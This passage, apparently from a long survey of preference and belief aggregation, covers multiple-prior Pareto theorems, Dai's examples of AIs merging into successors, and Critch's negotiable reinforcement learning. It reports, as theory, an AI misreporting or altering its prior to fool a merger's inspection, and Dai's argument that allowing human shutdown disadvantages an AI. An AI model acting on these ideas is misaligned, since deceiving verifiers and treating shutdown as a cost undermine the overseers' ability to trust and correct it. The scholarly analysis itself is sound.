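*Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber 2015) shows how general the problem is. It assumes that the members and the group have complete, transitive and continuous rankings, use expected utility for lotteries with known chances, and never prefer an act whose outcome they like less in every state. Nearly every rule that economists have proposed for choosing without a precise prior satisfies these assumptions, including the maxmin rule. If each member also has some choice that only he or she cares about, the group can meet the strong Pareto condition only when everyone is an ordinary Bayesian agent with the same prior. State-dependent utilities, which let Dick and Jane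 compromise as Bayesians, don't help members who dislike uncertainty.

### Only the priors that everyone accepts

In *Robust Social Decisions* (2016), Danan, Gajdos and colleagues let both the members and the group leave some pairs of options unranked. Each follows Bewley's rule, with one utility function and a closed convex set of priors. Dick's expected utility for the plan that depends on the weather runs from 3 to 7 across his priors, so he doesn't rank it against the film, and neither does Jane. The outing then causes no conflict, because they have no shared preference for the group to override.

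The paper asks what a group must do to respect every preference that all members do share. If each member has a choice between sure outcomes that only he or she cares about, the answer is

$$u_0=\sum_i a_i u_i+b,\qquad P_0\subseteq\bigcap_{i:\,a_i>0}P_i,$$

where no weight *a*ᵢ is negative and at least one is positive. The group's utility is a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and it may use only priors that belong to the set of every member with positive weight.

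Suppose the European Commission is evaluating a climate policy for France and Britain. The French government puts the chance that warming will reach 4°C under the policy between 10 and 50 per cent, and the British government puts it between 40 and 60. The Commission's own estimate must then stay between 40 and 50 per cent.

Suppose the Commission also took seriously a 30 per cent chance of warming reaching 4°C, and had to compare a payment to Britain if that happens with a lottery that gives Britain a 35 per cent chance of the same payment. The first is better under every British prior, and France is indifferent, so the Commission has to find the first at least as good. But at 30 per cent the lottery is better, so the Commission must exclude that prior. Each member with positive weight can exclude priors in this way, using choices that matter to nobody else.

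A member with a single prior has even more power. If the British government were certain that the chance was 45 per cent, the Commission would have to adopt 45 per cent exactly. If it were certain that the chance was 55 per cent, the Commission would have to give one of the two governments no weight. This seems to create a bad incentive, because a government could gain influence by claiming more precision than it has.

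Dick and Jane each have a single prior and the two priors differ, so one of them must get zero weight and the group has to copy the other. Letting the group hold a range of priors doesn't prevent this. Suppose the group values the bicycle at .25, halfway between their values, and holds every probability from .1 to .3. The difference between acts F and G was (*P* − .2)(*U* − .25) − .015 + *e*. When *U* is .25, the product is zero for every *P*. With *e* at .001, G is then better by .014 under every prior in the range, although both members prefer F.

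Their unanimity ranking respects F, because it also leaves the value of the bicycle unsettled and pairs each prior with the tastes of the member who holds it. Danan and colleagues' group has one utility function, which settles every question of taste. The theorem shows that a group that settles its tastes first can't rely on leaving its beliefs unsettled to preserve all its members' agreements.

Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, points out that economists who study trade had already found the same overlap condition. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if E is true. If Dick's range for E were .1 to .5 and Jane's were .4 to .6, he would sell the ticket only above 50 cents and she would buy it only below 40 cents, so they wouldn't bet. If Dick's range ended at .3, any price between 30 and 40 cents would suit both. So the group can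 give weight to both of them and still respect every agreement exactly when their different beliefs give them no reason to bet.

Whether the overlap is a sensible belief for the group depends on where the ranges come from. If the French evidence excludes anything above 50 per cent and the British evidence excludes anything below 40, only values from 40 to 50 fit all the evidence. But in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, Crès, Gilboa and Vieille give an example where the overlap is overconfident, or in their words "an optimistic mix of the pessimistic views of the experts". One expert thinks that state 1 is at least as likely as state 2, and another thinks the reverse. The only probability they both accept is exactly one half, so the group would become a precise Bayesian agent although both experts are very unsure.

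A set of priors divides probabilities sharply into plausible and implausible, and one might suspect that this causes the impossibility. Nakamura tests the idea by giving each agent a function *c* that measures how implausible it finds each prior. The agent finds *f* at least as good as *g* when

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))+c(p)\ \ge\ \sum_s p(s)\,u(g(s))\quad\text{for every } p.$$

A prior can block this preference only if it favours *g* by more than *c*(*p*), which is larger for less plausible priors. The most plausible priors have *c*(*p*) = 0, and every agent needs at least one of them. Otherwise, the agent would consider a sure outcome at least as good as a slightly better one.

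Suppose Dick finds .19 the most plausible probability for E, Jane finds .21 the most plausible, and both find nearby values almost as plausible. Nakamura proves that the group's *c*(*p*) must be at least as large as each member's *c*(*p*) times that member's weight. If both members have positive weight, the group's *c*(*p*) is above zero everywhere, because no probability has a *c*(*p*) of zero for both. A group's *c*(*p*) can't be above zero everywhere, so one member must again get zero weight. This happens even though these preferences need not be transitive or satisfy independence, and so give up more of the Bayesian model than Bewley's rule requires.

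### Agreement where tastes agree

Danan and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker condition. The group must respect a shared preference between two acts only if all members rank the acts' possible outcomes, and every lottery over them, the same way. A ticket that pays money meets this test when Dick and Jane both value money linearly. The acts F and G don't, because Dick would rather have a 25 per cent chance of a holiday than a bicycle and Jane wouldn't. The group thus doesn't have to respect the spurious agreements that the impossibility theorems depend on.

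As long as all members rank some pair of outcomes the same way, a group meets this condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of theirs and

$$P_0\subseteq\operatorname{conv}\Big(\bigcup_i P_i\Big).$$

The right-hand side is the convex hull of all the members' priors. For the two governments, it runs from 10 to 60 per cent. If the French range were only 10 to 30, the governments would have no prior in common, and the full Pareto condition would exclude one of the governments. The hull would still run from 10 to 60, so it would include 35 per cent, which neither government considers plausible.

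The group may hold the whole hull or any closed convex part of it, because the Pareto condition requires the group to have certain preferences but allows it to have more. Removing priors from a set can only add preferences, since fewer priors have to agree. So if the whole hull meets the condition, every smaller set inside it does too, including a single prior. Dick and Jane's group may hold everything from .1 to .3, or .17 to .22, or just .17. Brunnermeier and colleagues' rule compares total welfare under every weighted average of the members' beliefs, so it corresponds to the largest set and leaves the most pairs of acts unranked.

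The weaker condition might discard too much, since people's tastes are rarely identical. Kurata and Nakamura address this worry by extending a condition that Antoine Billot and Xiangyu Qu introduced in 2021. The group has to respect a preference if every member would still hold it after adopting any other member's probabilities. Suppose again that the ticket yields a painting if E happens, and that the painting is worth 3 dollars to Dick and 1 dollar to Jane. At a price of 5 cents, both would want the ticket even if they swapped probabilities, because the lowest value it can have under either person's probabilities and tastes is .1 × 1 = .10 dollars. At 20 cents, both want it given their own probabilities, but Jane would refuse it given Dick's. The group must therefore respect their agreement at 5 cents but may ignore it at 20. This condition allows exactly the same groups as the common-taste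 one, so those groups already respect many agreements between people whose tastes differ.

### When members reserve judgement

The Pareto condition applies only when every member has a preference. Kurata and Nakamura argue that a group should also take account of members who can't decide. Their dual condition requires that if no member finds one act at least as good as another, the group doesn't either. If the members and the group all have single priors, this is the weak Pareto condition, because a Bayesian agent who doesn't find one act at least as good as another strictly prefers the other. If members have several priors, the dual condition also covers cases where some of them can't rank the two acts.

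They illustrate it with two politicians, Ann and Bob, comparing a reform with the status quo. The reform gives each a utility of 30 in state A and −70 in state B, while the status quo gives 0. If state A has probability *p*, the reform's expected utility is 100*p* − 70, which equals the status quo's at *p* = .7. Ann's probabilities for state A range from .6 to .8 and Bob's from .2 to .3.

| | Probability of state A | Expected utility of the reform | Judgement |
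|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | .6 to .8 | −10 to +10 | undecided |
| Bob | .2 to .3 | −50 to −40 | status quo is better |
| A group that keeps only .8 | .8 | +10 | reform is better |

The hull runs from .2 to .8, so Danan and colleagues' weaker condition allows the group to keep only .8 and adopt the reform. That seems wrong because one member is undecided and the other is firmly opposed, and the dual condition forbids it.

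Suppose the dual condition applies only where tastes agree. Then however we pick one prior from each member's set, the group's set must contain some weighted average of those priors. If we pick .6 for Ann and .3 for Bob, the group needs a prior from .3 to .6. Any such prior also lies between the two numbers in every other combination, so a single prior satisfies the condition. The group could hold .5 alone, at which the reform is worth −20.

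How much uncertainty the group must keep depends on whether its members' sets of priors overlap. The table applies the conditions to Dick and Jane, to Ann and Bob, and to the two governments.

| What the group respects | Dick .1, Jane .3 | Bob .2 to .3, Ann .6 to .8 | France .1 to .5, Britain .4 to .6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every shared preference, with diverse tastes and weight for both members | impossible | impossible | any part of .4 to .5 |
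| Shared preferences where tastes agree | any part of .1 to .3 | any part of .2 to .8 | any part of .1 to .6 |
| The dual condition where tastes agree | at least one prior from .1 to .3 | at least one prior from .3 to .6 | all of .4 to .5 |

The dual condition doesn't make Dick and Jane's group keep more than one prior, since neither of them is unsure. But both governments are undecided about paying 42 cents for a ticket that pays 1 dollar on 4°C of warming, so the Commission must be undecided too, which it couldn't be with a single prior. It has to keep every probability that both governments accept. The dual condition is rare in pushing a group away from a single prior. Danan and colleagues' conditions would let the Commission hold 45 per cent as its only probability.

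The dual condition fails badly if it applies where tastes conflict. Suppose Ann and Bob both hold every probability of state A from .2 to .8, and the reform gives Bob −70 in state A and 30 in state B, the reverse of Ann's utilities. At .8 Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform, and at .2 Bob does. So neither finds the status quo at least as good as the reform, and the condition then bars the group from finding it so. But the reform lowers the sum of their utilities by 40 in both states, so a group that weights them equally must prefer the status quo, whatever priors it holds. Kurata and Nakamura prove that under the unrestricted condition, the group can give weight to several members only if those members hold the same single prior. Otherwise it has to adopt one member's tastes, even if everyone holds the same set of priors.

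Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, apply the dual condition to members who agree on all probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes. Each member has a set of utility functions, and for every combination of one function from each member, the group must keep a weighted sum. If Dick values the bicycle at anything from .1 to .3 of a holiday and Jane at anything from .2 to .4, the group has to keep every value from .2 to .3. The condition doesn't need to be restricted to members with similar tastes here, because members who share all probabilities can't arrive at the same preference through conflicting beliefs. They also study a much weaker requirement, that the group never reverses a strict preference all members share. The group then needs to keep a weighted sum for only one combination.

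### Choosing with a set of priors

Once the group has its set, it still has to choose between acts that the set leaves unranked. Danan and colleagues show that nearly any way of completing the ranking amounts to choosing how cautious to be. If the completed ranking is transitive and meets a mild continuity condition, it scores each act by

$$V(f)=\alpha(f)\min_{p\in P_0}EU_p(f)+\big(1-\alpha(f)\big)\max_{p\in P_0}EU_p(f),$$

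where α(*f*) lies between 0 and 1 and measures the caution with which the group treats that act. When α is always 1, this is the maxmin rule.

Suppose Dick and Jane's group holds every probability from .1 to .3. If α is always .75, the group buys the 1-dollar ticket below 15 cents, sells it above 25, and stays out in between. If α is always .25, it buys below 25 cents and sells above 15, so at 20 cents it would rather take either side of the bet than stay out. If this group judged each trade separately, an outsider could sell it a ticket at 24 cents and buy the ticket back at 16, for a certain profit of 8 cents. Since α may vary from act to act, the group could also behave exactly as if its prior were .2. The formula therefore excludes few choices at prices between 10 and 30 cents.

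Pivato and Tchouante also leave the group's degree of caution open, because they see it as a question of prudence, separate from the choice of the group's utility and beliefs. They allow members to have different attitudes to uncertainty as well as different sets of priors. Their conditions restrict only the group's utility and its set of priors, so a group of timid members could be bold.

Other theorems assume that the group is cautious. In *Utilitarian Preferences with Multiple Priors*, Alon and Gayer (2016) consider Bayesian members and a group that follows the maxmin rule. Two restricted Pareto conditions hold exactly when the group's utility is a weighted average of the members' utilities and its set of priors contains only weighted averages of theirs. The group may choose a set smaller than the whole hull, and this choice can affect whether it trades. At a price of 20 cents, a group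 that holds .22 to .28 buys the ticket, one that holds .12 to .18 sells it, and one whose set includes .2 never gains by doing either. Alon and Gayer need another axiom, which favours avoiding uncertainty, to make the group keep the whole hull.

*Preference Aggregation with a Robust Pareto Criterion* (Li, 2022) derives the same result from one axiom, which uses a set of reasonable beliefs, such as the hull. The group must prefer *f* to *g* if, under some belief in the set, *g* is worse for every member than *f* is under any belief in the set. Staying out is worth 0 to Dick and Jane whatever the probability of E, and buying at 20 cents has an expected loss of 10 cents under Dick's probability. The group must therefore stay out, even though buying has an expected gain of 10 cents under Jane's. It must also decline at 11 cents, where Dick expects to lose a cent and Jane expects to gain 19. A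 single pessimistic belief is enough to reject the ticket, so a group that doesn't already favour extreme caution has little reason to accept the axiom.

These rules also ignore how many members hold each view. In an example from Crès and colleagues, nine experts give an event probability .4 and one gives it .1. The hull runs from .1 to .4, and it would be the same if nine said .1 and one said .4. Their solution is to hold a set of weights *W* instead of allowing every possible weighting. When the experts have the decision maker's tastes and follow the maxmin rule with their own sets of priors, the group's set and its scores are

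$$P_0=\Big\{\sum_i w_i p_i : w\in W,\ p_i\in P_i\Big\},\qquad V_0(f)=\min_{w\in W}\sum_i w_i V_i(f).$$

If the lone expert's weight can be anything from .05 to .2, and the others share the rest equally, the range is .34 to .385. If the opinions are reversed, the range is .115 to .16. The two formulas always lead to the same choices, so the decision maker needs each expert's score for an act but not their prior. Yang's rule for pooling opinions after evidence, described earlier, has the same form.

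Crès and colleagues derive the rule from the axiom that if every expert values an act at least as highly as the average of that expert's values for some other acts, the group must do so too. This excludes the overconfident overlap described earlier. With a 1-dollar ticket on each of the two states, each expert values one ticket at 50 cents and the other at nothing, so both find a sure 25 cents at least as good as the average. But a group that assigns each state a probability of exactly one half values both tickets at 50 cents, so it values the sure 25 cents below the average and violates the axiom. *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions* derives the same rule from ordinary unanimity, by requiring one method that works for every possible panel and uses only the experts' values for the act in question.

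Two papers from 2025 give the group more to work with than one fixed set. The planner in *Robust Social Planning* first combines the members' robust preferences, as Danan and colleagues do, and then selects a set of priors. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) keeps each expert's set separate and applies two tests to a claim that one act is at least as good as another:

- Some expert's priors all support the claim.
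- Every expert has at least one prior that supports it.

A claim needs to pass only one of the tests if the group's ranking has to be complete, but must pass both if the ranking has to meet a weak form of transitivity instead. When Ann and Bob's tastes agree, their group chooses the status quo under both rules, because all of Bob's priors and some of Ann's support it, while the reform fails both tests. For Dick and Jane, who have one prior each, the complete ranking treats buying and not buying as a tie at every price between 10 and 30 cents, and the other ranking reproduces their unanimity ranking.

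## From 2008: why two AI systems might refuse to merge into one Bayesian

The conditions so far restrict how an existing group ranks its options, but they don't address whether anyone would agree to join it. In 2008 the computer engineer Wei Dai asked when AI systems would choose to become one agent. Dai first argued that they often would, then found cases where two Bayesian AIs would refuse to merge into a Bayesian but would agree to merge into something else.

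### Trading and merging

*trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), a mailing list post, starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the owners of the new company must monitor managers whose interests differ from theirs.

Two AIs could avoid that cost too by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then giving it all their information and assets. Each would have to check the new AI only once, while they were building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. A whole society of AIs might therefore merge into one. Minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves could instead adopt a common utility function, with a trusted third party checking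 that they did. This process might stop when two blocs remained, because there would be no third party left to check them.

A note at the end of the post specifies that the new AI would maximise expected utility using a weighted average of the original priors and, separately, a weighted average of the original utility functions. Less than two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) gave two examples where AIs would reject such a merger.

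### Paperclips and staples

One AI's goal is to make paperclips, and the other's is to make staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, but both can fail, for instance if they fight a ruinous war or if each converts half of the accessible universe.

Suppose each AI would win a war with probability .4, while a joint successor could reach the paperclip target with probability .95 or the staple target with probability .94. A successor that maximizes the sum of the two utilities would make paperclips. The staple AI would get nothing, so it would rather fight. A fair coin toss between the two goals would give the AIs chances of .475 and .47, which both would accept. But a Bayesian agent never ranks a coin toss above both of its possible results.

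The successor that makes paperclips satisfies both Pareto conditions. The paperclip AI prefers guaranteed paperclips to the toss, so the two AIs don't share a preference for the toss that the successor could override. The merger fails because it leaves one AI worse off than it would be without a deal.

The AIs can solve this by tossing the coin first and then building a successor that pursues only the winner's goal. That successor is an ordinary Bayesian. The loser would want to back out, so both AIs must give up control of their assets before the toss.

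Bargaining over the utility weights is less reliable. With a weight of about .497 on paperclips and .503 on staples, the successor is indifferent between the goals and could choose by tossing a coin. If it then found that its chance of reaching the staple target was .941, it would make only staples.

Weights work better when the AIs don't yet know which goal is easier. Suppose a survey will show that one goal has a .95 chance of success and the other .85, and both AIs think each goal is equally likely to be the easier one. A successor with equal weights would wait for the survey and pursue the easier goal. This gives each AI a .475 chance of achieving its goal, compared with .45 from a coin toss. Dai's example depends on the AIs knowing the chances before they merge.

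The result also depends on the AIs' all-or-nothing goals. If each AI valued its share of the universe at the square root of that share, a successor that weighted their goals equally would give each AI half, and one with a weight of .6 on paperclips would give the paperclip AI about 69 per cent.

### The combination lock

In Dai's other example, Dick and Jane are AIs that disagree about a fact. They find an alien safe with a combination lock and, from tomorrow, can try combinations for 1 dollar each. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Because their priors differ, Dick is 90 per cent sure of one combination and Jane is 90 per cent sure of another. They have to decide today whether to merge.

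If Dick and Jane stay apart, each tries a combination and assigns the attempt an expected value of .9 × 3 = 2.7. A successor that averages their priors gives each combination a probability of .45, so it values an attempt at 1.35 and tries neither. Dick and Jane can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

The example requires Dick and Jane to differ in utilities as well as priors, although Dai presents only the priors as different. Each AI must care only about its own dollar and its own prize. If they had the same goal, each would value the other's dollar and prize as much as its own. Both would then value two attempts at 2.7 in total and two saved dollars at 4, so both would welcome a successor that tried neither combination. This fits the earlier result that averaging priors never overrides a shared preference when tastes are identical.

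| Arrangement | Combinations tried | Dick expects | Jane expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay apart | both | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Successor with averaged priors | neither | 2 | 2 |
| Successor with Dick's prior | Dick's | 2.7 | 2 |
| Coin toss over whose prior to use | the winner's | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Successor that judges each AI's utility by that AI's prior | both | 2.7 | 2.7 |

A different average would not help, because a successor with a single prior spends Dick's dollar on his combination only if it gives that combination a probability above 2/3, and likewise for Jane's. At most one combination can be correct, so their probabilities can't both be above 2/3. Dai's earlier note makes the mistake of setting the successor's beliefs separately from its values. The successor in the last row keeps each AI's beliefs together with that AI's values, as the best joint policies generally do, according to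 a 2017 theorem.

The coin toss that settled the dispute over paperclips fails here. If the AIs toss a coin to decide whose prior to use, each gets an expected 2.35. If the winner took everything instead, it would have one dollar for its combination and another for the alternative use, worth 4.7 in total, so each AI's expected value would still be 2.35.

Dick and Jane might still accept one of these mergers if it saved them enough in other ways. Each of them loses .35 with the toss and .7 with the averaged priors, but Dai's example leaves out the savings that made merging attractive. They could also write the two attempts into the merger agreement, or merge after trying the lock, but either option would deal only with disagreements they have already noticed.

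Their agreement to try both combinations is spurious in Mongin's sense, like the agreement to fight a duel. An outside planner could reasonably prefer to save the dollars. But in a voluntary merger, Dick and Jane can each refuse, and each believes that only the other would waste a dollar. So a Pareto condition that ignores spurious agreements doesn't make the merger acceptable to them.

Dai concluded that standard decision theory was made for individuals, and that AIs representing groups may need a broader idea of rationality. The examples show only that Bayesian AIs can have good reason to build a successor that isn't an ordinary Bayesian. How often this happens depends on how much the AIs disagree and how much they would save by merging.

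### Priors as weights of concern

It is possible to keep a single prior by describing the AIs differently. As in Dick's choices about the horse race, giving a state less probability has the same effect as caring less about what happens in it. So for any prior *q* that gives every state a positive probability,

$$p_i(s)\,u_i(f(s))=q(s)\left[\frac{p_i(s)}{q(s)}\,u_i(f(s))\right].$$

If we describe both AIs with the same *q*, their different priors become different values, which we can combine with a weighted sum as in Harsanyi's theorem.

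In the lock example, let *q* be the average of the two priors, with .45 for each combination and .1 for neither. Dick gives his own combination .9 and Jane's zero, so his utilities count double if his is correct, count for nothing if hers is, and are unchanged if both are wrong. An attempt on Dick's combination is now worth .45 × 6 = 2.7, while a saved dollar is still worth 2. The values are the same for Jane's combination, so the successor tries both.

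This produces the choices that Dick and Jane want, but the successor counts as a Bayesian only if utilities may depend on the state. Its choices would be the same with any other *q*, so *q* doesn't indicate how likely the lock is to open. The successor stops serving Dick if Jane's combination turns out to be correct. He gives up nothing according to his own prior, but if he doubts that prior at all, he should hesitate to sign.

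### Fallback options

The terms of a merger also depend on what each AI could get without one. The writer Scott Alexander describes *values handshakes*, in which two superintelligences that might otherwise go to war merge into one that holds both sets of values, weighted by each side's strength or chance of victory.

Suppose the paperclip AI would win a war with probability .6 and the staple AI with probability .3, and that otherwise both would lose. If the successor weighted their utilities two to one, it would make only paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. If they instead tossed a coin with two-to-one odds, their chances of success would be about .63 and .31, and both would prefer this to war. So for goals like these, the proportions have to set the odds of a coin toss rather than the utility weights.

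Alexander suggests that both sides might be able to predict who would win. If their predictions differ, there may be no deal. Suppose each AI thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Each then needs more than a 63 per cent chance of winning the toss, and they can't both have that.

AIs or countries that dislike risk have more room to agree. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a hypothetical race between the United States and China that will leave the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. If they value resources logarithmically and each has an even chance, each values the race the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer 5,000 each. Both still prefer an even split if one side's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 per cent. But the expected benefit of a deal shrinks as they learn who is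 ahead, so it is best to agree early.

Forethought assumes that the two powers agree on the odds. With these numbers, they could still make a deal if each thought it had a 90 per cent chance of winning, because each would settle for about 3,980 units. If each thought it had a 95 per cent chance, each would demand about 6,310 units, and no split would satisfy both.

### Verification and honest reports

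Dick and Jane can watch the successor being built and check that it follows the agreed formula. They also need to know that the priors and utilities they put into it are their real ones. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes processors that can prove that the expected model is loaded and its code hasn't been tampered with, provided one trusts the hardware's designer and manufacturer. This proof identifies the model but doesn't show what prior it acts on, and a neural network may have no separate part that contains one.

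The kind of successor that solved the lock problem can give an AI a reason to lie about its prior. As before, Dick gives event E a probability of .1 and Jane gives it .3. Suppose the successor will have one unit of resources whether or not E happens, and both AIs value resources linearly. If the successor maximizes the sum of their expected utilities, each calculated from that AI's reported prior, it promises the unit to Jane if E happens and to Dick if it doesn't. Jane's expected utility is then .3. But if she reports a probability of .05, the successor promises her the unit if E doesn't happen, which is worth .7 by her real prior. Dick then gets the unit only if E happens, which he values at .1.

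Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, study rules under which nobody gains by misreporting beliefs or values, and which choose the act that everyone finds best whenever there is one. If every act is available, such a rule must produce some member's favourite outcome in every state. A coin toss with fixed odds does this, with paperclips on heads and staples on tails. Such a rule therefore excludes compromises. Two AIs that each value the square root of their share of the universe would have to give one of them the whole universe in each state. On a fair toss, each would expect a utility of .5, while an even split would give each .71.

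The theorem applies to rules that rely on what members report, so a reliable way to inspect their beliefs could allow a compromise. Even then, Jane could change her prior to .05 before the inspection and pass without lying. This would be risky, because if the talks failed she would have to make decisions with a prior she originally thought wrong. Records of how she was trained might also expose the change.

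### Merging without explicit utilities

Dai returned to mergers in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. Hanson had argued that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people's property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need those laws. Dai also thought that an AI that lets humans shut it down could not merge with one that doesn't, so allowing shutdown could put an AI at a disadvantage. Both arguments depend on mergers being easy. Critics objected that future AIs may not have explicit utility functions to combine. Such AIs could still negotiate over a successor, but they would have no simple formula to check it against.

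In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo describe each agent by a single probability distribution over outcomes and define the agent's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. They prove that a combined distribution can make every agent strictly better off under logarithmic pooling with three or more outcomes, but never under linear pooling or with only two outcomes.

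Suppose Dick and Jane both give a film probability .9. Dick gives a concert .07 and a hike .03, while Jane gives the concert .03 and the hike .07. Each has an expected utility of −.386 under their own distribution. Linear pooling lowers this to −.403, while logarithmic pooling raises it to −.381 because it slightly increases the probability of the film, which both like most. The model doesn't cover the lock, where Dick and Jane disagree about which state they are in.

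## From 2017: the best joint policy for principals with different priors

Dick and Jane would both accept a shared AI that tried both combinations on the lock, because it judged each person's gains by that person's own prior. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Andrew Critch (2017) proved that the best shared agents always work this way. The paper also showed that such an agent must change its priorities over time, giving more weight to the values of principals who better predict its observations.

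Critch wanted to make it easier to negotiate over shared AI systems. Two nations that can't agree on what a joint system should do may each build their own, and a race would leave both with less time to make their systems safe. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) later restated the theorem, and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) restated it again and added a simulation.

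### Two outlooks and one policy

Each principal's outlook is modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to describe an agent that acts step by step without seeing everything. It specifies the world's possible states, how actions change the state, how likely each observation is in each state, and how much the principal values each possible sequence of states. The principals may disagree about all of this, even about which hidden states exist. Their models need to share only the agent's possible actions, its possible observations and the number of steps.

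A policy tells the agent what to do after every possible history of observations and actions. Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be a policy's expected utilities for the two principals, each calculated from that principal's own model. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for the other.

The agent may also choose at random between two policies at the start and then follow the chosen one for good. With a fair coin, each principal's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two policies. If we plot every policy as a point (*V*₁, *V*₂), these random choices fill in the lines between points, so the points form a polygon without dents. Pareto-optimal policies lie on its upper right boundary, where we can lay a ruler against the polygon without cutting into it. The slope of the ruler gives weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adding up to 1, for which the policy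 maximises

$$w_1V_1+w_2V_2.$$

Conversely, any policy that maximises this sum with positive weights is Pareto-optimal. If a weight is zero, the policy may not be Pareto-optimal, since an agent that gave Bob no weight might throw away something that only Bob wants.

### How the weights shift

The sum looks like the one Dick and Jane used when they added their expected utilities. Critch's contribution was to work out what it requires of an agent that keeps observing and acting. Suppose the agent makes one observation *o* and then takes one action *a*ₒ. If principal *j* gives the observation probability *P*ⱼ(*o*), the sum becomes

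$$\sum_o\Big[w_1P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1\mid o,a_o]+w_2P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2\mid o,a_o]\Big].$$

The agent can choose its action separately for each observation, so the best policy maximises each bracket on its own. Inside each bracket, principal 1's weight has changed from *w*₁ to *w*₁*P*₁(*o*).

The same argument applies to longer histories. At every step, the agent multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal assigned to everything the agent has observed so far. These probabilities take the agent's past actions as given, so principals don't gain weight by predicting what the agent will do. If the principals have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, which doesn't affect the agent's choice, so Harsanyi's fixed weights are a special case.

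Suppose Dick and Jane start with equal weights, and he gives E probability .1 while she gives it .3. If E happens, their weights become .25 and .75, the same as their shares of the money after they bet by the Kelly rule. Small differences in probability can add up quickly over many events. If one principal gives probability .6 to each of 50 events that happen, and the other gives .5, the ratio of the first principal's weight to the second's grows by a factor of about 9,100.

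### A hidden variable

The papers prove the theorem by building a third POMDP out of the first two. It starts with a coin toss that sets a variable *B*, which the agent never sees, to 1 with probability *w*₁ and to 2 with probability *w*₂. If *B* is 1, the world works as principal 1 believes and the agent's utility is principal 1's. If *B* is 2, principal 2's beliefs and utility apply instead.

A policy's expected utility in this combined process is *w*₁*V*₁ + *w*₂*V*₂. So the policies that are best for a single agent in the combined process are the ones that maximise the weighted sum for the two principals. As observations come in, Bayes' rule gives

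$$P(B=j\mid \text{history})=\frac{w_j\,P_j(\text{observations}\mid\text{actions})}{\sum_k w_k\,P_k(\text{observations}\mid\text{actions})}.$$

These are the shifting weights, rescaled to add up to 1. An engineer could therefore use existing methods for planning in a single POMDP to build an agent for two principals who disagree.

### Betting on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell illustrate the theorem with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

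If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives Alice the whole cake when the cake is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects .9 × 30 = 27 by their own probabilities. They both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities can't match the bet. Let *r* be Alice's weight and 1 − *r* Bob's. Since the colour doesn't affect what the cake is worth to them, giving it all to Alice scores 30*r*, giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it scores 20. The robot gives Bob everything if *r* is below 1/3, gives Alice everything if *r* is above 2/3, and splits the cake in between. At exactly 1/3, it could use the colour to choose between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, but Alice would never get more than half. The same is true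 for Bob at 2/3. Whatever the weight, at least one of them expects no more than 20.

A robot that applies the same weights again after the observation can abandon its own plan. If it weighted Alice and Bob equally and chose its whole policy in advance, it would choose the bet, because their expected utilities add up to 54 with the bet and 40 with splitting the cake. If it then saw a red cake and added their utilities again with equal weights, it would split the cake. The shifting weights prevent this by counting Alice nine times as much as Bob once the cake turns out to be red.

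Economists had already used shifting weights for groups whose members discount the future at different rates, as in *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016). If Dick's discount factor is .98 a year and Jane's is .95, a plan that starts with equal weights has to count his utility about 1.36 times as much as hers after ten years.

The cake bet is also spurious in Mongin's sense, since no shared probability for red would lead both to accept it. The bet lowers their total utility from 40 to 30 whatever the colour, so an *ex post* planner with equal weights would make the robot split the cake.

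### Choosing the starting weights

The starting weights determine which Pareto-optimal policy the robot follows. For the cake, there are five such policies that don't involve tossing a coin.

| Alice's starting weight | If the cake is red | If it is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below .05 | all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| .05 to .18 | split | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
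| .18 to .82 | all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| .82 to .95 | all to Alice | split | 29 | 18 |
| above .95 | all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |

The theorem gives no reason to prefer one row over another. As Critch points out, a policy that ignores one principal can still be Pareto-optimal, though two nations would be unlikely to agree to it. Whether each side accepts a policy depends on what it could get without a deal. Suppose Alice could expect 27.5 on her own and Bob 20. Alice would refuse the third row and Bob the fourth, but both would accept a fair coin toss between the two, which gives them 28 and 22.5.

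Weights alone don't determine that compromise. When Alice's starting weight is exactly 9/11, the two policies and every random mixture of them have the same weighted sum, so the principals must also agree on the odds of the toss. Critch suggests adjusting their utility functions very slightly to curve the boundary, so that each pair of weights determines a single point.

### A robot on a frozen lake

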